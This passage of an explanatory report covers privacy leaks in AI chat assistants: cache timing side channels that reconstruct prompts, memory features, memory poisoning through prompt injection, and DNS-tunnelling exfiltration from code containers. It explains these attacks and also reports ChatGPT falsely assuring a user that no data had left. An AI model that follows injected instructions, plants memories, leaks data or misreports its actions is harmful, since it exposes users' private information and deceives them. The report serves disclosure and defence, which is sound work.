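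The more direct remedy for a connection fault is for the server to close any connection on which a request stopped halfway, discarding the unread answer, and open a new one. This takes time, and a sudden wave of cancellations would force the servers to open many connections at once, perhaps when they are already busy. OpenAI also strengthened its Redis cluster to reduce connection errors under extreme load.

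Automated tests can look for all of these faults before users encounter them. A test program creates two accounts, puts a random marker in one and tries to retrieve it from the other through every function that returns stored data, including document search and saved conversation states. Ibrahim and colleagues used markers with 122 random bits and confirmed before each experiment that the marker was absent from the place they would search. A match therefore could not plausibly be a coincidence or something the model made up.

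Such tests work well for a missing ownership check, which fails every time. Connection faults are harder to catch because they depend on timing. The tests have to run many requests at once and cancel some of them partway, and even then a rare fault can escape. Suppose one request in a million receives the wrong answer. A test of 10,000 requests has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

of seeing it happen, while a service that handles 100 million requests a day would misdeliver about 100 answers daily. Vendors therefore also need checks that run on live traffic and raise an alarm at the first mismatch. Google added monitoring and alerts as well as tests after the Vertex AI fault, and OpenAI improved its logging to detect any recurrence.

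Marker tests find only text that reaches the wrong account. Ibrahim and colleagues could also tell from the same llama.cpp server's response times whether it had recently processed a particular opening text. They warn that fixing the restoration flaw would not stop this leak.

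## What shared caches reveal through response times

Ibrahim and colleagues timed Qwen3.5-9B on a llama.cpp server. The first piece of a reply arrived after about 47 milliseconds if the server had recently processed the same opening text, and after about 1,150 milliseconds if it had not. The client received no one else's text, but on a shared server, a fast reply to text the client has never sent before suggests that someone else has sent it.

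### Why a cache hit is faster

A model first processes the whole context, computing keys and values for every token, and then writes the reply one token at a time. The user sees nothing during that first stage, so engineers measure the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply.

Prefix caching shortens the first stage by reusing stored keys and values. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), an early paper on this leak, explains that requests that begin with the same text share the keys and values for that text. The server finds the longest match between the start of a new request and text it has already processed, loads the stored keys and values for that match, and computes only the rest. A match is called a hit and the lack of one a miss. The match has to begin at the first token, so "Translate this letter" and "Please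 translate this letter" can't reuse each other's cache, even though they share nearly all their words.

The time to first token is roughly

T ≈ c + (n − m)/v + noise

where n is the number of tokens in the request, m is the number that match the cache, v is the number of tokens the server processes per second, and c covers fixed delays. A hit therefore saves m/v seconds.

In an invented example, a request has 2,000 tokens, the first 1,900 match the cache, and the server processes 10,000 tokens a second. Processing takes 200 milliseconds on a miss and 10 on a hit. Network delays and other traffic add random noise with a standard deviation of 150 milliseconds. An observer who knows the average response times for hits and misses uses the midpoint between them to classify each request. If the noise is normally distributed, a single measurement gives the wrong answer about 26% of the time. Averaging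 25 measurements reduces the standard deviation to 30 milliseconds and the error rate to below one in a thousand.

Measuring the cache changes it, because the first request stores its text and a second request with the same text may hit the entry the observer just created. A researcher who controls both accounts can avoid this by using new text for every measurement, but this is harder for an attacker who wants to know about one particular text.

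### Guessing a text piece by piece

Someone who suspects that a rival has pasted a certain draft contract into an assistant can test this by submitting the contract's opening. If the two users share a cache, a fast response supports the suspicion. This method can only confirm a guess about text the observer already has.

Unknown text is harder to recover, but confirming it one token at a time greatly reduces the number of guesses. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible texts of length L, and someone who can test only complete texts may have to try all of them. Someone who can confirm each token before guessing the next needs at most V × L guesses. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of ten tokens, that is 500,000 guesses instead of about 10^47. A language model reduces the number further by suggesting likely words first, such as "sincerely" after "Yours".

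However, this requires the observer to detect a single extra matching token, which saves only a tenth of a millisecond in the invented example. The number of measurements needed grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio, so matching the earlier accuracy would take about 90 million measurements for each guess. That makes plain timing impractical, and the most successful laboratory attack used a different signal.

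### Rebuilding prompts on test servers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, found that the order of replies can reveal a cache match. They studied SGLang, open-source software that serves a model to many users. When requests are waiting, SGLang's default scheduler moves those with the longest cache match to the front to make better use of the cache. One extra matching token saves very little computing time, but it is enough to change the order, so the server can answer a correct guess before the wrong ones, and a client can see the difference.

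Wu and colleagues' attack, PromptPeek, uses a language model on the attacker's own machine to guess the next token, then checks the guess by the order in which replies arrive. The attacker has only an ordinary user's access, but knows how the target model splits text into tokens and how the server schedules requests. The attack also requires the victim's keys and values to remain in the memory of the chip that handles the attacker's requests. Wu and colleagues tested it with simulated users on their own server, which ran Llama2-13B on one Nvidia A100 chip with 80 GB of memory.

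| What the attacker knew | What the attacker sought | Success rate | Average share of text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | The whole prompt | 95% | 81% |
| The template | What the user had filled in | 99% | 99% |
| The user's input and the model's reply | The template | 98% | 91% |

The success rates include partial recoveries. With no background knowledge, PromptPeek recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts completely.

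More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but rare words could take thousands. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. Rare words raised the average for attacks on whole prompts to between 126 and 212 guesses per token, depending on the type of prompt. These counts exclude the extra requests needed to make the order visible. In the most worrying case, which also took the fewest guesses, an attacker who knew the template of a health prompt learned the user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 guesses. Many people may use the same template if an app supplies it.

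In *OPTILEAK*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the guessing more efficient. They trained the attacker's model on public questions from the victim's field, then trained it further on the tokens it had found hardest to predict, which were often specialist terms. On a set of finance questions, the average number of requests per token fell from 240.81 to 19.29. With a limit of 1,000 requests per prompt, the success rate rose from 2% to 90%.

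The finance result was the best of three. On two sets of medical questions, the same model's requests per token fell from 41.99 to 21.60 and from 628.50 to 208.72. The first round of training alone brought the finance average down to 20.81, which was nearly all of the gain. The attacker also has to know the subject, since a model trained on finance needed 54% more requests on one of the medical sets than a model with no special training. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital with its own private model, where a malicious employee can assume that most questions are medical. Like PromptPeek, OptiLeak ran on an SGLang server that the researchers set up, and it assumed that the attacker and the victim shared a cache.

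### Which commercial services shared their caches

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption on 17 commercial services in September and early October 2024. They tested APIs, which developers' programs use to send text to a model, and used their own accounts as both victim and attacker.

The "victim" sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. The "attacker" then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to first token. For comparison, the researchers also timed new random prompts, which could not be in the cache. Because the letters were random, the probability that two prompts would share even their first 15 tokens by accident was below 10^−25.

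After collecting 250 times of each kind, they calculated

D = the largest value, over all times t, of F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)

Here F_hit(t) is the share of possible hits whose first token arrived within t, and F_miss(t) is the same share for misses. Without caching, both groups come from the same distribution and D should be small. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if a D that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred million tests. They tested a single user first, then two users in one organisation, then two unconnected users.

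Tests detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, not a chat model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, which matched both companies' documentation.

The test could miss a cache. It detected no difference in DeepSeek's response times, even though DeepSeek's API reported how many tokens came from its cache. Those counts supported DeepSeek's statement that it kept each user's cache separate.

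Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. To their knowledge, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing of caches between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reported a similar test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, all of which documented separate caches for each organisation. All three kept accounts apart when called directly, even Fireworks, which had shared its cache in 2024. Fahey then sent the requests through OpenRouter, a gateway that gives developers access to many providers through one account. OpenRouter normally passes requests on under its own credentials, so all OpenRouter users appear to a provider as one customer.

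| Provider | Separate accounts, called directly | Separate accounts, through OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Hits in every sample that reported a count |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear difference in response times |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Hits reported in 4.8% of requests |

Fahey could detect the sharing at Groq and OpenAI without response times because each reply included the number of tokens that came from the cache. The sharing stopped when OpenRouter users supplied their own credentials for each provider. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked for access to the code, but did not respond after he sent an invitation.

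The providers had separated their customers correctly, but the gateway had removed the information that identified each customer. Fahey mainly proposes that gateways pass on a label for each user and that providers keep a separate cache for each label. A chat assistant needs something similar if its app sends everyone's messages to the model servers under one internal account. Neither audit tested the ChatGPT or Claude apps, so the results do not show how those apps divide their caches.

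### Does a busy service hide the signal?

These attacks may need quiet servers, while real services are crowded and unpredictable. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Gu and colleagues, who could not reliably detect one additional cached token in preliminary experiments. A single mistake ruins the rest of a reconstruction. They also doubted that the attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* was a practical threat, because the paper tested it locally, without network delays, and had to clear the cache between repeated measurements.

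Other users' requests also limit the attack. PromptPeek recovered shorter stretches of text once there were more than 200 simulated users, because new requests filled the chip's memory and pushed out the victim's data. At the rate Wu and colleagues assumed, 200 users together send less than one request per second. A large service also spreads its traffic over many machines, so the attacker's request may never reach the one that holds the victim's text. Wu and colleagues left that problem for future work.

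Network noise gives much weaker protection, at least for long texts. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated their timing test over a real internet connection with an average round trip of 78.4 milliseconds, and could still separate all the cached requests from the uncached ones. When they simulated more variable networks, separation remained perfect until the standard deviation of the added noise exceeded 100 milliseconds. At 500 milliseconds, a cached request was still faster than an uncached one in 85% to almost 100% of random pairs, depending on the model. However, the researchers ran these tests on their own server, so the simulation represents bad connections better than it represents delays from many people using a server at once.

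Fahey detected cache sharing on Fireworks, a working commercial service, from an average difference in response time of about 42 milliseconds over 250 pairs of measurements. The token counts from Groq had no timing noise. Longer cache storage would also help an attacker. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists cache lifetimes of five minutes for Claude, five to ten minutes for OpenAI, an hour by default for Gemini, and hours to days for DeepSeek.

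The objection is therefore convincing for reconstructing a stranger's prompt token by token, which none of these researchers achieved on a commercial service. OptiLeak reduces the number of guesses but does not make each one easier to check, so the objection still applies. But it fails for someone who already has a long document and wants to know whether another customer has recently sent it. Checking this looks practical on a service with a shared cache.

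### What the defences cost

Giving each customer a separate cache prevents an attacker from detecting other customers' text, however precisely the attacker measures response times, because one customer's text can never produce a cache hit for another. However, the service must then repeat computation that customers could have shared. Chu and colleagues found that a separate cache for each user increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with Llama-2-13B, and by 8.3% to 38.9% with the larger Llama-2-70B.

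*CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from several of the PromptPeek researchers, reports a far larger slowdown, up to 14 times the delay for a 10,000-token input, but for a server that reuses nothing between requests. With separate caches, the server can still reuse its work on each user's own earlier messages, which helps in a chat because the software resends the conversation with every new question.

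How much cache reuse is lost by separating users' caches depends on what people send. In a set of multi-turn chats that Chu and colleagues examined, 31.47% of the cache could be reused within one user's requests and 9.45% between users. In a set of prompts for common tasks, the figures were 0% and 63.10%. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the benefits of sharing, since different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. Their expectation seems right for ordinary chats, but not for apps that put the same long instructions before every request.

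A cache shared across a whole organisation keeps other companies out, but an employee might still learn something about a chief executive's prompts. Gu and colleagues suggest that companies worried about this set up separate organisations for different groups of staff.

Chu and colleagues designed SafeKV to recover some of the speed lost to full isolation by sharing only the parts of the cache that seem harmless. Every new entry starts as private. Simple rules flag details such as email addresses and phone numbers, a small model checks for less obvious personal information, and a larger model handles the uncertain cases. These checks run in the background so that they do not delay replies. SafeKV also monitors how entries are used and makes an entry private again if it suddenly receives requests that look like probing. Compared with full isolation, SafeKV reduced the added delay by up to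 40.58% and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests.

CachePrune removes only the tokens that a detector marks as sensitive and stores the remaining stretches of text, which later requests can reuse even in a different position. Because the surrounding text may differ, the server recomputes about a quarter of the reused tokens to keep the replies accurate. On three sets of long documents, the average time to first token fell from 797 to 273 milliseconds, from 1,675 to 705, and from 1,554 to 342. Accuracy scores fell from 0.30 to 0.28 on the first set and from 0.25 to 0.23 on the second, and stayed at 0.24 on the third.

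These gains are probably larger than a chat service would get. The researchers compared against a server that reused nothing. They also prepared the cache by first sending each request with only its sensitive words replaced, so nearly all of the text matched by design.

Wu and colleagues simulated an attack on CachePrune. It recovered none of the marked tokens directly, but by guessing from the surrounding text it recovered 2.2% of them exactly and 6.4% in meaning. Any sensitive token that the detector missed was exposed again. Deciding what counts as sensitive is a harder problem. In one dataset, the detector marked 2.3% of what users wrote, mostly names, numbers and similar identifiers. The sentence "I am thinking of leaving my husband" contains no such identifier, but few people would want a stranger to be able to confirm that someone had typed it.

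For a chat assistant, CachePrune's strictest setting makes more sense. It treats everything the user writes as private and shares only fixed instructions and outside documents. In the dataset above, users' own words made up 8.8% of the prompts, so most of the text could still be shared. I would also exclude documents that the software fetched for a particular question, because a cache hit on an unusual document suggests what someone asked about.

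A server could instead delay its fast replies so that hits look like misses. Gu and colleagues note that the vendor would still save computing time, though users would lose the speed. Chu and colleagues object that response times for misses vary so much that a server would have to make hits nearly as slow as the slowest misses. Another option affects only attacks that use the order of replies. Wu and colleagues suggest that SGLang's scheduler ignore small differences in match length, so that an attacker would have to guess several tokens at once. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, guessing two together means up to 2.5 billion combinations, although an attacker using a good language model would need to try far fewer.

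### Effects between requests in the same batch

Requests in the same batch can affect each other even without a shared cache. The most common effect is on speed, because a long request from one user can delay another user's reply.

The number of requests a server processes together can also change the wording of a reply. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of the steps can affect the answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but reordering it as (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A server may divide its sums differently for a batch of forty requests than for a batch of four, which slightly changes the scores the model gives to possible next words. If two words have nearly equal scores, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply continues from that word. The effect depends mainly on the size of the batch, and no text from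 other users enters the context.

When Gu and colleagues sent identical text to OpenAI's embedding model several times, each number in the results varied by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001. They suspected that the cache stored its values less precisely or that different chips had handled the requests. They did not test whether other requests in the batch had an effect.

In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, one user's text could even change another user's reply. If each part accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, one user's tokens can fill a part and force another user's tokens to skip it. In principle, an attacker could choose text that does this on purpose. Gu, Fahey, Wu and Wang did not test for this, so their experiments provide no evidence that anyone can do it on a commercial assistant. Vendors can prevent it by setting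 the limit separately for each request.

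## How one conversation can affect later ones through memory

Unlike a cache hit, which changes how soon a reply arrives, memory changes what the reply contains. A user who mentioned in March that she is vegetarian can ask for dinner ideas in June and get recipes without meat. Memory can also lead the assistant to bring up a private matter in a conversation where she doesn't want it, and it can preserve an instruction that a stranger hid in a web page.

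Vendors build memory in two basic ways. The assistant can keep a list of facts about the user, or it can search the user's past chats when a question requires it. Current products combine the two, so users may find it hard to tell where a fact is stored.

### A stored list of facts

To save a fact, the model writes a structured request, and the software stores the text under the user's account. ChatGPT's tool for this is called "bio" internally, according to *HackedGPT*, a November 2025 report by the security company Tenable. The model uses it when the user asks ChatGPT to remember something, and sometimes without being asked, when a detail seems important.

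The software appends the list's entries to ChatGPT's system instructions without a search, so the model has them before it writes its first reply in a new conversation.

Each memory entry is a separate copy of what the user said, so deleting the original chat doesn't delete the entry. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved fact to delete both the entry and the chat where they first shared it. It may keep logs of deleted entries for up to 30 days.

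Claude saves memory entries as topics while a chat is still in progress, so a deadline that moved this morning is available in the next conversation. An older version, which some Enterprise customers still have, writes one summary of the user's chats and updates it every 24 hours. Deleting a conversation also removes its contribution to that summary. In the newer version, entries remain after the conversation is deleted until the user deletes them individually, as Anthropic explains in its help pages.

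Anthropic also limits what Claude may save to memory. By default, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, though users can allow this. Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks.

Gemini's memory began as a list of statements that users added or asked Gemini in a chat to remember. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car". In November 2026 Google added a fuller "Memory summary". *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it sorts what Gemini remembers into categories such as work and relationships and keeps a history of changes. Google officially offers it only to paying adults in the US, but Keverenge also found it on a free account outside the US.

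Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, tested the summary by removing the fact that Ellis had two cats. Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it retained the fact that Ellis had changed something about cats. If the removed fact were a diagnosis, a record that the user had removed something about it could reveal nearly as much as the original entry.

### A search over past chats

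The other design works like the search over uploaded documents, but it searches the user's own chats. In Claude, each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, and the reply links to the chats it drew on. Anthropic cannot offer the search to organisations that manage their own encryption keys, because the stored conversations are encrypted.

ChatGPT's "Reference chat history" setting searches past chats, and it also derives information from them and revises that information over time. This makes deletion less simple than it would be with search alone, which cannot find a deleted chat. If the user turns the setting off, OpenAI schedules the derived information for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats.

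In *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, a 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported finding a section of recent conversation content in ChatGPT's system instructions. The instructions also contained saved memories, insights about the user and data about how the person used the product. The model therefore received material from old chats whether or not it was relevant to the current question.

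OpenAI's newer "improved memory" continually updates a broad summary of the user's circumstances instead of keeping a plain list. Users can read only a high-level version of this summary, which may omit details that OpenAI considers less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, as well as details from sources that the product does not display individually. Some users can still switch back to the list.

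### What users can see, stop and delete

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can inspect | A summary that may omit details, or the older list of saved memories | All saved topics | A summary sorted into categories, where available |
| Signs that a reply used memory | "Sources" below the reply, possibly incomplete | Tool calls for searches, with links to the chats | A "Your saved info" label, occasionally wrong |
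| What can survive deletion of a chat | A saved memory made from it | A memory entry made from it | The same information in a connected app |
| Effect of switching memory off | Past chats remain and can supply new memories if the user switches it on again | "Pause" keeps existing entries; "Reset" deletes them permanently | Past chats remain until the user deletes them |

Claude shows users most clearly what it has stored. Chats held while its memory is paused do not enter it later. In ChatGPT, users who want a fresh start may not get one by choosing "Delete and turn off memory". This option clears the information in the summary but keeps the chats, so the same facts can return when the user turns memory on again. "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact without deleting its source.

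Gemini can also find information in connected apps, such as Gmail. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from Gmail to delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the app. If they do only one of these, Gemini may still find the information in the app or in an old chat. Ellis advises users who want to remove everything to turn off Memory, delete all chats and switch off the "Keep activity" setting.

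Controls for a single chat can restrict what information enters it, what leaves it, or both. Google's Personal Intelligence draws on past chats, the user's instructions and connected apps to personalise replies. Google announced it in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* as a beta for paying subscribers in the US. The switch that turns it off for one chat is easy to misread, because it keeps earlier information out but what the user writes there can still personalise a later chat.

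According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's locked chats can use existing memory, but messages the user sends while a chat is locked do not personalise regular chats. According to OpenAI's page on projects, temporary chats also start with personalisation on, though ChatGPT keeps the user's last setting. Someone who expects a temporary chat to ignore earlier conversations may therefore get an answer shaped by them.

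### Carry-over that nobody wanted

Suppose a user discusses fertility treatment in one chat and a week later asks the assistant to draft a leave request to her manager. If the draft mentions the treatment, it includes something that doesn't belong in the request, but the vendor has not broken its promise, because she left memory on and both chats were ordinary ones. If the first chat had been in a ChatGPT project with project-only memory, mentioning the treatment in the draft would be a failure of isolation.

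In May 2025, the software developer Simon Willison asked for control over which older conversations ChatGPT considered, and specifically for memory within projects. OpenAI introduced project-only memory that August, and Willison wrote in *ChatGPT release notes* that it was the memory feature he had most wanted.

Even when memory is helpful, it can spread information further than the user expects. For example, ChatGPT may use a remembered location or diet when it writes a web search query, which sends that detail to the search provider.

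Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, measured a related kind of leak between tasks. They gave teams of AI agents work in software engineering, in running software systems (DevOps) and in data engineering. In the 228 tasks that tested leakage, a team first worked on task A, which contained unique marker strings that the instructions declared private. It then worked on task B in the same session. The score for each pair was

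leakage = (markers from A that appear in B's output) / (all markers in A)

On average, GPT 4.1 mini repeated 2.6% of the markers, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B 4.7% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 4.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell between GPT and Qwen. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If each task had leaked all of its markers or none, the best and worst scores would correspond to about 6 and 11 tasks out of 228, which is too small a gap to rank the models.

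The way the agents passed messages had a clearer effect, which was significant for all four models. With GPT 4.1 mini, teams arranged in a chain leaked nothing, while teams arranged as a branching tree leaked 6.2%.

In tests with Llama, Mazumder and colleagues also checked whether their measure rose when they made leakage more tempting. The correlation was 0.146, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.308, so the data are also compatible with no relationship.

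These rates are not estimates for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Both tasks ran in one session, so no memory feature had to store and retrieve anything. The models were small and far less capable than the strongest products of late 2026. The study also counted only exact matches, so an agent that paraphrased a secret would score zero. On the other hand, the agents were told which strings were private, whereas a consumer assistant has to infer without a label that fertility treatment is off limits in a letter to a manager. The study does show that labeling text as private in the context does not reliably keep it out of the next task.

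### How an outsider can plant a memory

A prompt injection normally lasts as long as the conversation that contains it, but if it causes the model to write a memory, it can affect later conversations until somebody finds and deletes the entry.

The attack begins when a user asks the assistant to read a page, document or email that contains an injection. The model follows the injection and requests a new memory entry, which the software saves under the user's account because the request has the same form as any other. When the user starts a new chat about something else days later, the software loads the entry and the model takes it into account.

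Text from a web page can gain priority when memory carries it into a later chat. In the first chat, it arrives as tool output, to which ChatGPT's training gives the lowest priority. In the later one, it appears with the system instructions, which have the highest, and it may have no sign that it came from a web page. Siu and colleagues call this memory poisoning. In their framework, a violation at one step corrupts the context for later steps, so an action can be insecure even if nothing suspicious happens in the chat where the user sees it.

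In May 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced memory, Rehberger showed that documents, images and web pages could make ChatGPT store false facts about the user, for example that the user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability, a distinction that vendors and researchers still dispute.

He then planted a memory that made the assistant in ChatGPT's macOS app send the user's later messages and its own replies to a server he controlled. The assistant displayed an image from that server, and the web address the app requested to fetch the image contained text copied from the conversation. ChatGPT's website already checked addresses for this kind of abuse, but the macOS app did not. In September 2024 OpenAI released a version of the app that stopped data from leaving this way, but outside content could still create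 memories.

### When the assistant already has the history

The 2024 attack collected what the user typed after the attacker planted a memory. Once ChatGPT began loading material from past chats into its system instructions, a single injection could expose chats from before the attack without planting a memory. In his 2025 demonstration, Rehberger had ChatGPT process a malicious PDF whose hidden instructions made it copy recent conversation content from its system instructions and send it to a third party.

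The data got out because OpenAI's address check approved addresses on certain trusted domains, one of which belonged to a cloud storage service where anyone can open an account and read the log of incoming requests. Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that he had reported this gap and several others in October 2024, and the underlying problem more than two years before the post. In the month before he published, he repeatedly asked OpenAI about a fix and received no update. He had noticed changes to how the check worked, and he withheld the exact text of his injection because the flaw might still be open.

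### Why a separate browsing model was not enough

OpenAI had also tried to limit what a malicious page could access by having a second model, which Tenable's researchers call SearchGPT, open pages for ChatGPT. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories or conversation. In the researchers' example, the account had a saved memory to use emojis in every reply, which ChatGPT followed but SearchGPT did not.

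SearchGPT was very susceptible to prompt injection, but it had no access to the user's memories or chat history, so a page that took control of it found no private data to steal. However, SearchGPT's report became part of the main conversation. Tenable's researchers used a malicious page to make SearchGPT end its report with further instructions. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT, which did have access to the user's memories and chat history, reread the conversation, found those instructions in what looked like its own earlier reply, and followed them.

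In the notation of Siu and colleagues, OpenAI had removed the permitted flow from the memories to the browsing model, but not the one from the browsing model to the main conversation. A summary of a page is no more trustworthy than the page. OpenAI could have let the browsing model return only narrow kinds of answer, such as a price or a date, but then ChatGPT could not have summarised articles, which is one of the main reasons people ask it to open a page.

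Tenable listed seven vulnerabilities and techniques, one of which was passing instructions through SearchGPT. Three others were ways to deliver the initial injection to ChatGPT: through comments on an ordinary blog, through a site that appeared in search results, and through a link that opened ChatGPT and submitted a prompt automatically. In the search version, the user only had to ask a question, without clicking a suspicious link. But the researchers made their test site about a team with an invented name, so it had few competitors in the results. They showed that the attack works when the malicious site is found, but did not measure how easily an attacker could reach people who ask about popular subjects.

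The remaining findings were ways to make the attack harder to notice or more damaging. A display fault hid part of a reply from the user but not from the model. The address check accepted links on a search engine's domain, including ones that redirected visitors to other sites. SearchGPT's report could also make ChatGPT save a memory, and the researchers used one such memory to make ChatGPT leak private information with every later reply, in any conversation.

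Tenable did most of its work on GPT-4o, including the demonstration of the planted memory, and confirmed that several of the attacks also worked on GPT-5. It disclosed all seven findings to OpenAI and wrote that the two had worked together to fix "some of the vulnerabilities". Tenable did not specify which ones in the report, so it is unclear whether OpenAI fixed the flaw that allowed the planted memory. The report describes tests by researchers and no attacks on real users.

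In January 2026 the security company Radware described another attack on ChatGPT that used planted memories to persist across conversations.

### What each defence leaves open

During Tenable's demonstration, ChatGPT displayed the notice "Memory updated" only after it had saved the entry. If the software instead showed the proposed text and waited for approval, an attentive user could refuse an entry unrelated to the conversation. Claude comes closer to this for one category, sensitive topics. It saves nothing about them until the user has turned on a setting, and then displays a notice each time it saves something so that the user can review it.

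People who have approved ten sensible entries may not read the eleventh, though, and an attacker can word a malicious entry like an ordinary preference. Approval also works better for a list of entries than for the newer designs. If the assistant keeps a summary that changes continually, there is no single point at which to ask the user. If it searches past chats, malicious text can stay in an old conversation until a later search retrieves it, without any request to save a memory.

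OpenAI's Sources display and Claude's links to past chats help users trace an odd reply to its cause, though OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor behind a response. Asking the assistant what it remembers is even less reliable. Ellis found that Gemini's answers to such questions were inconsistent and often incomplete.

Provenance would be more useful if the software recorded it when the model wrote the entry. Nobody can yet trace exactly which text caused a model to write something, but the software knows everything that was in the context at the time. It could therefore label a memory m with

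origin(m) = every source that had text in the context when the model wrote m

and refuse to treat m as an instruction if the set includes a web page or an outside document. This errs on the side of caution, and the cost builds up. Suppose a user discusses a news article and mentions that she is moving to Leeds. The entry about Leeds now carries the article's label. When the software loads it into the next chat, every memory from that chat inherits the label too, and before long most of the list is under suspicion. The software could exempt entries that closely match something the user typed, which would cover many ordinary facts.

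A change history helps with removing false entries from memory. Gemini's summary has one, and ChatGPT offers version history for saved memories on some plans. Claude does not log individual memory edits by members of an organisation, so an administrator investigating an attack may struggle to work out when a false entry appeared.

**Separating projects.** Project-only memory prevents a memory planted in a general chat from reaching the project. It also prevents an injection in one of the project's files from influencing chats elsewhere through memory. When a user switches an existing project to this setting, OpenAI removes the project's information from the memory used outside it, though this can take a few hours. Users have to remember to turn the setting on for each project because they can't apply it to all projects at once.

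Inside the project, nothing separates one chat from another. ChatGPT doesn't show a list of project memories, so a user who suspects a planted instruction has to find the conversation it came from, then delete that conversation or move it out of the project. In a shared project, ChatGPT can draw on any chat or file, and the owner can open the project to anyone who has the link. One member's malicious document could therefore affect ChatGPT's replies to another member, even though neither can see the other's personal memories.

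**Blocking outbound links** was OpenAI's remedy in 2024, and it reduces the harm even when an injection succeeds. It works only if every version of the product applies it, which the macOS app did not, and only if the trusted domains are safe. Reputable companies ran both the cloud storage domain that Rehberger used and the search engine domain in Tenable's tests, but the storage service let outsiders read its access logs, and the search engine redirected visitors to outsiders' pages. Rehberger recommended that OpenAI shorten the list of trusted domains, publish it and let business customers set their own. Publishing the list would show attackers where to look, but he and Tenable found gaps without a published list, and customers could have objected to domains they had no reason to trust.

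A planted memory can also do harm without sending any data out. If an attacker planted a false entry that the user prefers a certain brand of supplement, or has no allergies, it would affect the assistant's advice for months without triggering an address check. Attackers who do want the data can extract it through displayed links and images, the containers in which assistants run code, or the previews that other apps generate for links.

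## Paths between accounts through code containers, shared links and apps

When a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks ChatGPT for a chart of last year's spending, the model writes a short program, which ChatGPT runs in a container. The program needs the spreadsheet and may need a charting package that the container lacks. OpenAI has to supply both without opening the container to the internet or to other customers. In 2026 the security company Check Point found an unintended connection from these containers to the internet, and another between containers belonging to different accounts.

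### A way out through name lookups

OpenAI designed the container so that programs inside it could not contact outside servers, and direct attempts to do so failed. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's other routes to the outside had their own controls. The web search tool restricted what chat content could go into a query. A custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up with particular instructions, files and connections, could send data to an outside service only after a dialog showed the user the destination and the data, and the user approved.

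These controls did not cover DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A program in the container could not connect to an outside server, but it could still look up the server's address. If a DNS server doesn't have the address stored, it forwards the query until it reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner therefore sees the exact name the program looked up, which can contain encoded data. The response returns by the same route and can carry data into the container. Security engineers knew of this technique, called DNS tunnelling, long before chat assistants existed.

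A domain name can hold at most 253 characters, so a large file would take thousands of lookups. But an attacker rarely needs the whole file, and the malicious prompt could make ChatGPT read it, pick out the important parts and send only those.

In one demonstration, the researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, described symptoms and asked for an interpretation. ChatGPT gave one, and the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the medical assessment. The user saw no warning. When asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not and that the file was in a secure internal location.

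That answer fitted OpenAI's design but was wrong about what had happened. According to Check Point, the model operated on the assumption that the container could not send data, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's consent. A rule in the network software would not have depended on how the model classified the lookups.

The victim had to either paste a malicious prompt into a chat or use a malicious GPT. People might plausibly paste one, because many websites offer ready-made prompts that supposedly make ChatGPT more productive. Check Point suggests that an attacker could advertise the prompt as a way to unlock paid features, which would also explain its strange-looking text. Once the victim pasted the prompt, every new message in that chat could leak. With a malicious GPT, the victim only had to open it and use it normally. The flaw could have given people who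 build GPTs access to users' conversations, which OpenAI does not allow.

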